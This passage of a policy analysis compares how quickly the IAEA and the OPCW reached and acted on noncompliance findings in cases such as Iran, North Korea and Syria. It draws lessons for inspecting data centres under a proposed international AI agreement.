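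| Romania | 1992 | June 1992, oral | Same report | Same meeting | Same meeting | None requested |
| North Korea | After 26 May 1992 | 22 February 1993 (at most 272) | Same report | 1 April 1993 (38) | Same day | 8 April 1993 (7) |
| Iran, first case | 14 August 2002 | 6 June 2003 (296) | 10 November 2003 (157) | 24 September 2005 (684) | 4 February 2006 (133) | 29 March 2006 (53) |
| Libya | 19 December 2003 | 22 December 2003 (3) | 20 February 2004 (60) | 10 March 2004 (19) | Same day | 22 April 2004 (43) |
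| Syria | 24 April 2008 | 19 November 2008 (209) | 24 May 2011 (916) | 9 June 2011 (16) | Same day | 14 July 2011 (35), discussion only |
| Iran, second case | 27 September 2018 | 11 November 2019 (410) | 31 May 2025 (2,028) | 12 June 2025 (12) | 9 September 2026 (454) | 27 October 2026 (48), discussion only |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. Iraq's case starts with Security Council resolution 687, which mentioned member states' reports that Iraq had sought material for nuclear weapons. North Korea's starts with the first inspection, because the gap in its records emerged over the following months. Iran's first case starts when an exile group revealed secret sites at Natanz and Arak, and its second when Israel's prime minister named the warehouse at Turquzabad in a speech at the UN. Libya's starts with its own confession, and Syria's starts on the day American officials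 gave the IAEA their evidence about the bombed building.

The later dates are more certain. Findlay dates the finding on Iraq to 15 July 1991 in his text and 18 July in a footnote, but the Security Council used 18 July when it condemned Iraq a month later. He also dates the first reports on North Korea and Iran to June 1992 and September 2002, but the table starts from the first report that set out a specific problem. The Board's 2005 resolution on Iran cites the November 2003 report as the basis for its finding, and its 2025 resolution cites the report of 31 May 2025.

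### North Korea, 1993

Among the states that resisted inspectors, North Korea got the quickest finding. Laboratory analysis suggested it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and satellite images showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix demanded a special inspection, which takes inspectors to places the state has not declared, but North Korea refused.

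The Board took up the matter on 22 February and three days later gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board met again on 18 March and extended the deadline to the end of the month. On 1 April it found North Korea in noncompliance and reported the case to the Security Council, 51 days after Blix's demand.

The Board was able to act this quickly because it could rely on the refusal and on the agency's inability to verify that nothing had been diverted, without having to establish what was in the waste stores. It also faced a deadline, since withdrawal from the treaty takes effect after three months.

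The quick finding achieved less than the Board wanted. The Council's president made a statement a week later, and on 11 May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider and to let inspectors do their work, but it imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it was due to take effect. Inspectors never got into the two sites. According to Findlay, the Council then ignored the case for some years. It first imposed sanctions in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the finding and only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

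### Iran's first case, 2002 to 2006

The Board could have found Iran in noncompliance in November 2003. By then, Iran had admitted most of the undeclared work, and the Board had received the report it cited when it made the finding 684 days later.

The Board waited because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. Iran had promised them in October 2003 that it would suspend uranium enrichment, and in November 2004 it accepted a broader suspension in the Paris Agreement. A finding would have put pressure on the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, and the three governments wanted to keep that threat in reserve. Iran restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment, on 8 August 2005. The Board found Iran in noncompliance 47 days later.

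The Board then held back its report for another 133 days to allow more talks. Iran broke the agency's seals at its Natanz enrichment plant on 10 January 2006, and the Board sent the report 25 days later. Both decisions came soon after Iran stopped observing part of the suspension, and their timing had little to do with new evidence.

The delay had a real benefit, because Iran left the Natanz plant idle for most of that period. But it also gave Iran time to work elsewhere. Hassan Rouhani, who led the Iranian negotiators, later said that Iran had installed equipment at its conversion plant in Isfahan during the talks.

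After receiving the Board's report, the Council acted in stages. A 2015 resolution, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), lists the Council's earlier actions on Iran, beginning with a president's statement and resolution 1696, both from 2006. Resolution 1696, adopted in July, ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. The Council first imposed sanctions in resolution 1737 on 23 December, 322 days after the Board's report and more than three years after the report on which the finding was based.

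### Iran's second case and the resolution of September 2026

In the second case in the table, by contrast, the finding came 12 days after the report, but another 454 days passed before the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. That step required a separate resolution, as Reuters noted, and the Board did not adopt one for more than a year.

The four governments that sponsored the finding called the duty to report "mandatory" in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), but acknowledged that the Board had deferred the report in June and September 2025 and again in March 2026. In November 2025 and June 2026, the Board adopted resolutions on Iran but did not report the finding. The sponsors said that each time, the Board was giving Iran a chance to change course. They evidently read the Statute's "shall" as an obligation with no deadline, which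 lets a government call the report compulsory and still put it off indefinitely.

During those 454 days, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, with Israel starting the day after the finding. Grossi withdrew all inspectors by the end of June because of the danger. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation, which took effect on 2 July. Grossi told the Board in September that a national law could not create obligations for the IAEA, but by then his inspectors had returned to only one facility, the Bushehr power plant.

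On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Britain, France and Germany were then using a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal to bring back UN sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that they had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its safeguards obligations and dealt with its enriched uranium. The parties did not agree, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

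The Cairo agreement lasted 72 days. On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium stockpile and access to the bombed sites. Iran International's *Iran says IAEA vote nullified inspections deal with UN watchdog* reported that Iran cancelled the agreement the same day. The Board had still not reported Iran to the Security Council, so holding back that step did not protect the agreement.

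A new war began on 28 February 2026. In June the Board adopted another resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It used the wording of paragraph 18 of the standard safeguards agreement, calling access to Iran's uranium "essential and urgent", and repeated that the agency could not rule out diversion. On the overdue report, the Board promised only to stand ready to address "the timing and content". Davenport and Rostampour of the Arms Control Association describe the resolution as a finding of noncompliance, but the text only refers back to the finding of June 2025.

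Iran responded by providing less, and the sponsors said it gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility from June until Grossi's next report on 1 September. Eight days later, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the Board asked Grossi to send the Security Council and the General Assembly the new resolution, those of June 2025 and June 2026, and his latest report. It called on Iran to take the steps he needed to establish that the country's declarations were complete and that it had not diverted nuclear material. He was to keep reporting before each quarterly Board meeting and send copies to the Security Council. The Board also endorsed a diplomatic settlement and urged Iran to enter talks without preconditions. It did not ask for sanctions. The resolution's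 sponsors said its "one narrow purpose" was to carry out the Board's duty under the Statute.

By September 2026, governments were much more worried about Iran's uranium enriched to 60% than about the breach found in 2025, which was Iran's failure to explain old uranium traces. The agency's estimate from just before the attacks was 440.9 kilograms, and inspectors had not been able to check it since. Grossi had warned in 2025 that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

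The delay also made Iran's defence easier to argue. Its foreign ministry spokesman said the report had no basis because the circumstances described as violations resulted from the attacks. This is a serious argument about the bombed sites, where Iran says safe access is "materially impossible". But it does not apply to the finding itself, which the Board made a day before the first attack and which dealt with failures going back to 2019. If the Board had reported Iran in June 2025, it would have been easier to keep those failures separate from the dispute over the bombed sites.

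### The Security Council's response to the 2026 report

The Council was already divided over whether it could discuss Iran. Russia and China argue that the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's work on the subject. China repeated this in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, where Russia asked for a vote on whether to hold the meeting. Britain answered, in a United Nations transcript from June 2026, that the return of sanctions had put six earlier resolutions back in force.

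One day after the Board's vote, Russia and China opposed an effort to revive the Council's sanctions committee on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September they vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions, although it had 11 votes in favour (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October (Global Issues, 2026, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*). The draft concerned the old sanctions, not the Board's report, but the veto made it fairly clear that any new measure would also be blocked.

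The Council met to discuss the report itself on 27 October. Grossi asked Iran for access "without any further delay", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. As of early December the Council appears to have taken no decision on the report. Iran has not softened its position. In November its ambassador said that blaming Iran for the disruption of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

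The delay in reporting probably lost the Board some credibility and made its case less clear, but it is hard to identify any Council action that it prevented. A report in the summer of 2025 would have reached the Council before 18 October, so Russia and China could not have argued that the subject was closed, but they could still have vetoed any new measure. An earlier report would not have kept the inspectors in Iran either, since the war began within a day of the finding. The UN sanctions returned 346 days before the Board's report, through a procedure that did not require one.

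### What caused the delays

Disputes over access took the most time. Almost three years passed between the inspectors' only visit to the bombed Syrian site, in June 2008, and the Board's finding. In the second Iranian case, the agency asked in January 2020 to visit two sites, and Iran agreed only in late August. The accused states delayed deliberately, and could use the time to clean a site or wait for a friendlier Board.

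A refusal delays a finding only if the Board treats it as a reason to keep asking. When North Korea refused, the Board treated the refusal as grounds for a finding and reached one in 51 days. The agency kept asking Syria and collected more information as a result, but it spent much of the time waiting for cooperation that did not come.

Laboratory work took months, a delay nobody chose. In Syria's case, the first written report, which included the sample results, came less than five months after the visit. At Turquzabad in Iran, inspectors took samples in February 2019, and the Board received a written report on the uranium particles in November. The wait was worthwhile because the particles were among the hardest facts for Syria or Iran to explain away. In Iran's first case, laboratories were still tracing the origin of enriched uranium particles in 2005, but that cannot explain the wait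 for a finding that rested on a report from 2003.

The table leaves out the delay that occurred before the agency knew it had a case. Israel bombed the Syrian building on 6 September 2007, and the agency received the American evidence 231 days later. By then there was no longer a reactor to inspect, so secrecy had deprived inspectors of the best evidence. American and British officials had talked to Libya in secret for about nine months before its announcement in December 2003, and that secrecy helped to produce a voluntary confession. Governments kept this information from the agency for their own reasons, such as protecting sources or completing a deal.

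The Board's calendar affects the timing of a finding less than it seems to. A report that just misses a regular meeting might wait about three months for the next, but the Board called special meetings for Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993 and Iran in February 2006. More often, governments plan around the calendar. In November 2024 the Board requested an assessment by March or "at the latest by spring 2025", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The report came out on 31 May, just in time for the June meeting. The Board made its finding only 12 days later, partly because the resolution's sponsors had spent the previous six months waiting for a report they meant to act on.

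Negotiation was the main reason for the long waits after a damning report. It accounts for most of the 684 and 133 days in Iran's first case and, according to the sponsors, for the 454 days in the second. The first delay came with a suspension that inspectors could check. In the second case, the Board deferred the report without getting a comparable commitment, and the sponsors concluded that its patience "has not led to improved cooperation". The sponsors wanted the report, and their statement understates their own part in events. The United States was at war with Iran, and Britain, France and Germany had brought back the UN sanctions. Even so, Iran was giving inspectors less access at the end of the period than at the beginning.

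Gathering votes is the hardest cause of delay to measure, because diplomats rarely publish their counts. Support was easy to find in 1991, when 31 of 35 members backed the finding on Iraq. In June 2025 the sponsors had enough votes for a finding, but the same governments might not have voted to report Iran that day. Some may have supported the finding only because the report would come later, in which case the delay helped the sponsors win a majority.

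### Whether the IAEA is slow

The median time from the report on which a finding was based to the finding is 16 days. The median is 79 days when counted from the first report the Board received. Counted that way, the second Iranian case took 2,040 days, more than five and a half years.

A defender of the IAEA could accurately cite the shorter measure, and a critic the longer one. The longer measure is the better test of how soon the procedure dealt with a violation, because by May 2025 the Board already knew about Iran's undeclared uranium and had adopted five resolutions since 2020 urging Iran to cooperate. The shorter measure is better for judging whether the Board can decide quickly once it has an assessment and enough members want a decision, which it clearly can.

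Leaving out Romania, which has no exact starting date, the other six cases took a total of 5,813 days from first suspicion to the report to the Security Council. About 77% of that time came before the report that led to the finding, 13% between that report and the finding, and 10% after the finding. The second Iranian case accounts for half the total, but without it the share before the report is still 69%. The Board's vote, which its critics tend to focus on, was therefore usually one of the quicker steps. The Secretariat and the Board still share responsibility for the wait for the report, because the Director General can write a firm conclusion sooner and the Board can demand one.

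These figures cover only seven cases and should not be used to predict how long another would take. Iraq had just lost a war and was under orders from the Security Council. Romania and Libya had disclosed their violations themselves. In the other four cases, two of which concern Iran, a government resisted an ordinary inspection system. Intervals have grown since the 1990s, but the states and the evidence also changed, so we cannot conclude from the dates that the Board has become slower.

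The sample also leaves out every case that ended without a finding. In September 1981, for example, the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify what was happening to the fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. According to Findlay, both governments then agreed to additional safeguards, and by the following June he reported significant progress. The Board did not find either state in breach. Counting only findings makes the procedure look slower at solving problems than it has sometimes been, and leaves out the cases the Board dropped.

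The drafters of an AI agreement mainly have to decide which step should have a deadline. Suppose the council had to vote within 60 days of a report on a breach. If the clock had started with the report that led to the finding, this rule would have changed only the first Iranian case, and a Director General might respond to it by writing a vaguer report or sending it later. A rule that every finding must go to the Security Council within 30 days would have changed both Iranian cases. Neither rule would have shortened Syria's three years of refusals. Shortening them would have required a deadline for letting inspectors in, with a vote on the refusal itself once the deadline had passed.

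## Fixed deadlines under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, which is an inspection at short notice on another member's territory. The accused state normally has to open the site within about five days of receiving notice. Most other steps up to the inspectors' final report also have time limits, but the governments that read the report have no deadline for deciding whether the state has broken the treaty.

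The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the convention, which took effect in 1997. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, carry out the inspections. All 193 members belong to the Conference of the States Parties, which meets yearly. Between those meetings, an Executive Council of 41 governments deals with compliance.

### From the request to the final report

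Article IX of the convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, covers the request and the Council's role. The timetable is in Part X of the Verification Annex, which the site publishes as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

To start an inspection, a state sends a request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request names the country to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, and the rule the state suspects that country of breaking, and it must include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The state can withhold the exact location until the Director-General has to pass it on to the country, at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

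The table assumes that the request includes the location, that the team lands exactly 12 hours later, and that everybody then uses all the time the treaty allows.

| Step | Limit in the treaty | Time since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Council can stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request | 12 hours |
| Team lands | At least 12 hours after the state receives notice | 12 hours |
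| State starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after landing | 24 hours |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after landing | 48 hours |
| State lets the team in | 108 hours after landing | 5 days |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after access | 8.5 days |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team's return | About 12 days |
| State receives the draft final report | 20 days after the inspection | 28.5 days |
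| Final report | 30 days after the inspection | 38.5 days |

The five days before access are mostly for negotiating the perimeter. The requesting state draws a line at least 10 metres outside the buildings it suspects. If the accused state objects, it can propose a wider line and negotiate for 24 hours at the airport and another 72 at the site. If the two sides still disagree, the wider line becomes the final perimeter, but the accused state must let the team inside the original line within 108 hours of landing. Meanwhile, the inspectors can film the exits, check departing vehicles and take air and soil samples just outside the perimeter. The deadlines are shorter for most declared plants, where the state must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and let it in after a briefing of at most three hours.

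The longest path to a final report is therefore 12 hours of notice, 108 hours until access, 84 hours of inspection and 30 days of writing, or 38 and a half days. It could lawfully take somewhat longer, because the treaty tells the team to arrive "in the minimum time possible" but sets no maximum, briefings do not count toward the 84 hours, and the inspected state can agree to an extension. That is still short compared with the roughly seven months Iran took in 2020 just to agree to two IAEA visits.

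### Why stopping an inspection takes three quarters of the Council

The Council can stop a challenge inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all its members vote to do so because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, and Council debate cannot delay it.

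This kind of rule is called a reverse vote, because the step happens unless enough governments object. Three quarters of 41 members is 31 votes. If both states in the dispute have seats, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of them abstain, miss the meeting or are still waiting for instructions from home. If the Council had to authorise the inspection by its usual two-thirds majority, the requesting state would need 28 votes, and every undecided government would in effect be voting no. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, also requires approval, from at least 30 of the 51 members of its council, for an on-site inspection.

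Under the reverse vote, the requesting state does not have to prove its suspicion. Instead, the accused state has half a day to convince most of the Council that the request is an abuse. This seems fair for an inspection, since its purpose is to gather missing facts, and a mistaken one would disrupt the accused state for a few days and perhaps expose some secrets. The same rule would be much harder to justify for a finding of noncompliance, where a mistake could bring sanctions on an innocent country.

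An AI agency's council could use a reverse vote to avoid some of the bias in its findings. On a 35-member council divided as the IAEA Board was over Iran in June 2025, stopping an inspection would take 27 votes. Neither the 19 governments that voted for the finding nor the 16 that did not could reach that number alone, so inspections in Texas and in China would both go ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its challenge inspections on Article IX of the convention, but instead of a reverse vote it requires consensus on a council led by the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

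However, a reverse vote cannot force a state to admit inspectors. The 1998 American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A government that sees its data centres as strategic assets would probably want the same exception in an AI treaty. Under the convention, the final inspection report must assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received, so a refusal would at least be recorded.

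### What the Council has to decide afterwards

The Director-General sends the final report to every member. The Council must review it "as soon as it is presented" and address whether the state has broken the convention, whether the request was within the convention's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask. If the Council finds abuse, it considers whether to charge the requesting state for some of the cost.

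The quoted words set when the Council must start its review, but no provision sets a deadline for finishing it. The voting threshold also changes, because Article VIII requires two thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes, to decide matters of substance. Abstentions therefore help the accused state, whereas in the first vote they would have helped the inspection go ahead. The requesting and accused states may both take part in the review, and Article IX does not repeat the rule that excluded them from the first vote.

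If the Council does find a problem, Article VIII has it ask the state to put things right "within a specified time", which the Council chooses for itself. It can recommend further action to the Conference, which has three options under Article XII:

- It can restrict or suspend the state's rights under the convention until the state complies.
- It can recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions, if the violation could seriously damage the convention's purpose.
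- In cases "of particular gravity" it must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The last of these is an obligation, but the Conference decides which cases are grave enough, so it has about as much discretion as the IAEA's Board. None of the three has a deadline.

### Why no state has asked for a challenge inspection

No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2019, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2019). The OPCW had carried out 7,266 routine inspections by then. No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since, but the OPCW runs exercises to keep its staff ready for one.

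States have often suspected violations. Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at Guantánamo Bay. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury and asked the OPCW to test samples in England, but did not demand to see a Russian laboratory. The United States has since concluded that Russian forces used chemical weapons in Ukraine, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues for requesting an inspection of Syria, citing research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war.

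The usual explanations start with the risk that an inspection will find nothing. An accused state has up to five days to clean a site, and it would present a clean report as proof of innocence. The requesting state also has to support its suspicion with information, which may expose a spy or a surveillance method. It can also expect a request in return to inspect one of its own military sites or chemical companies.

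Governments also have less hostile ways to get answers. They can ask another member for an explanation, which it must supply within ten days. The Director-General can send a fact-finding mission after serious allegations of chemical weapons use, a power that the International Peace Institute (2017) describes as inherent in the office. A special Council decision of 2013 already let inspectors visit sites in Syria that other members identified, so a challenge inspection there would have added less than it seems.

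The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that. Early on, some officials and analysts worried that the provisions would lose credibility if nobody used them. That worry was reasonable, because after almost thirty years even a well-founded first request would look like an extreme step. An AI agreement could avoid this by selecting a small share of large data centres by lot each year for short-notice inspections. Inspectors would get regular practice, and a visit would not amount to an accusation.

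### Syria, from the attacks to the suspension

No state has asked for a challenge inspection, so the best evidence of how the OPCW reaches a finding is the Syrian case, which took a different route. Syria joined the convention in September 2013, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the weapons Syria had declared. But reports of chemical attacks continued. By October 2019, a fact-finding mission set up in April 2014 had identified 18 incidents in which chemical weapons were used or probably used. The mission's job did not include establishing who used them.

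A joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN was responsible for identifying the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Syria's government for four attacks and the Islamic State for two, but its mandate ended in November 2017 after Russia vetoed an extension in the Security Council. The following June, the OPCW's Conference gave the task of identifying perpetrators to the Secretariat, which set up an Investigation and Identification Team.

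| Date | Step | Days since the previous step | For–against–abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2017 | First of three attacks at Ltamenah | | |
| 8 April 2020 | Team's first report | 1,111 | |
| 9 July 2020 | Council decision with a 90-day limit | 92 | 29–3–9 |
| 14 October 2020 | Director-General reports that Syria has not complied | 97 | |
| 21 April 2021 | Conference suspends some of Syria's rights | 189 | 87–15–34 |

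The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March 2017, and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital on 25 March. According to the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the attacks affected at least 106 people. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that these findings were the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

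The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the three attacks and any chemical weapons it still had, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. China, Iran and Russia voted no, but the decision passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed (OPCW, *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council*, 2020). Masterson (2020), in *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*, called the decision the OPCW's most formal finding of a violation since the convention took effect.

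The decision's best feature was that it settled the next step in advance. The Director-General had to report within 100 days on whether Syria had complied. If Syria had not, the Council would recommend, without voting again, that the Conference act at its next session. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, had to vote again before it could report Iran.

Syria completed none of the three measures. The Conference began its next session on 30 November 2020 but split it in two during the pandemic, and did not vote until the second part, in April 2021. It suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation. This was the first suspension in the OPCW's history, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

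The German broadcaster DW reported the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. The decision passed easily because the Conference requires two thirds of the yes and no votes and doesn't count abstentions. Under the Council's rule, which requires two thirds of all members, the decision would have needed 129 votes from the 193 members, 42 more than it received.

The suspension came 378 days after the team's report and 1,489 days after the first attack. About three quarters of the 1,489 days passed before the report, almost the same share as in the IAEA's cases. For much of that time, nobody at the OPCW had the job of identifying the attacker.

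The 90-day limit helped the OPCW to act but had no visible effect on Syria. In November 2023 the Conference still complained of Syria's "continued possession and use" of chemical weapons and adopted collective measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to the country (OPCW (2023)). Cooperation improved only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government.

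In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at sites that Assad's government had never declared, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The discovery supported the Conference's 2021 conclusion that Syria had "failed to declare and destroy all of its chemical weapons". The Conference had inferred this from the attacks, because a state that uses sarin must have possessed it.

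Syria regained its rights on 9 July 2026, six years to the day after the Council's decision. Under the 2021 terms, the Conference would restore them once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all the measures. Instead, the Council restored them, on a proposal that 66 countries sponsored, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that the OPCW cited a "change in circumstances". Governments can evidently depart from conditions they set themselves, and in this case they had a good reason to do so.

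### Whether inspectors should name the attacker

Russia and Syria never accepted that the Secretariat could assign responsibility. At the July 2020 session, Russia presented a joint statement on the team's report on behalf of 19 countries, including China, Iran and Syria. Russia argued that the convention gives the Secretariat no such power, that only the Security Council can hold a state responsible, and that the 2018 vote had in effect changed the treaty without amending it. Russia had an obvious interest in this view, because it had used its veto to end the previous investigation. But the legal objection deserves an answer, since the treaty does not mention an attribution team.

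Supporters of the team answered that Article VIII requires the Conference to review compliance and the Secretariat to report any doubts it cannot resolve. Under the annex's rules on alleged use, inspectors must also report anything that might identify where a weapon came from. The supporters' reading seems better, because a body that can establish that somebody dropped sarin, but must not record whose aircraft dropped it, would leave out the fact that governments most need.

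The team left the formal finding to governments and said it had no authority to rule on noncompliance. But its report was more direct than IAEA reports have usually been. It named the air force division that had carried out the sarin attacks, which left governments little to decide about the facts.

An undeclared data centre has a fixed location, so an AI agency would usually know which state was responsible for it. Responsibility for an incident would be harder to establish. If an AI system broke into a hospital's computers, inspectors might have to work out whose model it was, who was running it and whether anyone had ordered the attack. The treaty should explicitly give the Secretariat that job. Otherwise the first accused state will argue, as Syria and Russia did, that the inspectors had no authority to investigate who was responsible.

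### A challenge inspection of a data centre

The convention protects secrets through "managed access": inspectors enter the site, but the state can keep unrelated information from them. The state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to checking whether certain chemicals are present. It must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

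Inspectors can often manage without the computers at a chemical plant, but in a data centre the computers are the evidence. If an operator covered them and logged them off, inspectors would see only the cabinets. An AI agreement would therefore need its own list of what operators may protect and what inspectors must see. Operators could reasonably protect a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its code, its training data and their customers' files. Inspectors would still need to see the number and type of chips, their serial numbers, the cabling, the power records and the logs of what the machines had run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) has a similar list, which includes checking a site's total computing power against an agreed limit and examining records of large training runs.

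The convention's limit on laboratory tests could be adapted for software. Equipment inside the building could read the full logs and report only whether a run had gone over the AI agreement's limit. Both governments would have to trust the equipment, and engineers have not yet built any that two rivals would accept.

Random selection, which the convention also allows, would already work well. A site with 20,000 chips might have 2,500 servers. If the operator had tampered with one server in ten, inspectors who checked 45 at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one, but they would probably miss tampering limited to a handful of servers.

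Companies would resist even this. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield mentions this history in arguing that data centre inspections should cover only the largest clusters. Inspectors would also be hard to find. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of the requesting and inspected states from the inspection team. If China demanded an inspection in the United States, the same rule in an AI agreement would exclude a large share of the people who know how a frontier training run works.

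The time limits fit data centres less well, because the convention's drafters were thinking of tanks, pipes and residues that are hard to remove. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An operator could send a copy abroad over an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes and delete the original in less time than that.

| Time limit in the convention | What an operator could do in that time | Possible limit for a data centre |
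|---|---|---|
| 12 hours from notice to landing | Copy the model elsewhere, delete logs | Keep, but require operators to preserve all records from the moment of notice |
| 12 more hours before anyone records departing vehicles | Truck out servers | Start at notice, and record network traffic too |
| Up to 108 hours from landing to access | Finish a run, reinstall software, forge logs | 24 hours |
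| 84 hours of inspection | Little, if inspectors control the records | Keep |
| 30 days to the final report | Use or sell the copied model | 10 days |
| No limit on the Council's decision | All of the above | A fixed date for a vote |

Moving the hardware would be much harder than moving the data. To empty a site of 2,500 servers in the 24 hours before vehicle monitoring starts, an operator would have to remove more than 100 an hour, and satellite images might well show the trucks. But the convention's exit monitoring covers only vehicles, and inspectors may not search people or private cars as they leave, so someone could carry out the whole model on a few pocket-sized drives.

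Cutting the 108 hours to 24, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would leave less time to forge evidence, but an operator could delete it within an hour. To preserve the evidence, the agreement would have to require operators to continuously send tamper-evident copies of their logs to a store outside their control. The copies could stay encrypted until an inspection. If a state's records for the relevant weeks were missing, the council could treat the gap itself as a violation.

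The 12-hour limit for the reverse vote could stay, provided that the duty to preserve records applies before the result is known. The final report could come sooner, because data centre inspectors would rarely have to wait for chemical analysis. But a 10-day report would achieve little if the council could then spend a year reviewing it. The treaty should set a date for the council's vote on the report, and the council could follow the Syrian precedent by deciding in that same vote what will happen if the state does not comply.

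## Certifying national regulators instead of inspecting developers

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose leaving the inspection of developers to each country's own regulator. An international body would audit the regulator and certify the country, and other members would refuse AI products from countries without a certificate. They borrow this "jurisdictional certification" from aviation, shipping and finance, and Ho and colleagues cite some of the same models for their Advanced AI Governance Organization. A challenge inspection of a data centre, by contrast, would bring foreign inspectors into a developer's building, and a council of governments would still have to rule on whether the host country had complied.

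### What the proposal settles and what it leaves open

The International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues would write minimum standards for countries to put into their own laws. In their example, a regulator would license any training run above 10²⁴ operations, the companies that carry out large runs, and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. The organisation would then check whether a country's law contains the standards and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them.

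Small countries might not be able to afford such a regulator, so the organisation could monitor companies for them on request, while the government imposed any penalties. Trager and colleagues support this service by quoting Hans Blix, who once compared IAEA inspections to a lift company's and said that a sign announcing that the owner of the house had inspected the lift would be less credible. Blix's point is also a fair objection to the rest of their design, in which the largest AI countries inspect their own companies.

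Countries would enforce the standards through trade. Each member would bar products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and members could refuse to sell such countries advanced chips. In a stronger version, a country could get a certificate only if its law contained these trade bans. Governments usually hope that somebody else will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this version a government would have to change its law to avoid taking part. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch, and that other countries might drop the bans if one large market left.

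The proposal gives much less detail about the decision to certify. It mentions a certification body, whose staff the organisation's board might elect for limited terms. It does not specify whether the staff or the board would sign the decision, what majority it would need, how soon it would follow an audit, or how a country would lose its certificate. The organisation could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership with companies. Its board might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. If the board voted on certificates, the alliances that shape votes on noncompliance would also shape these votes.

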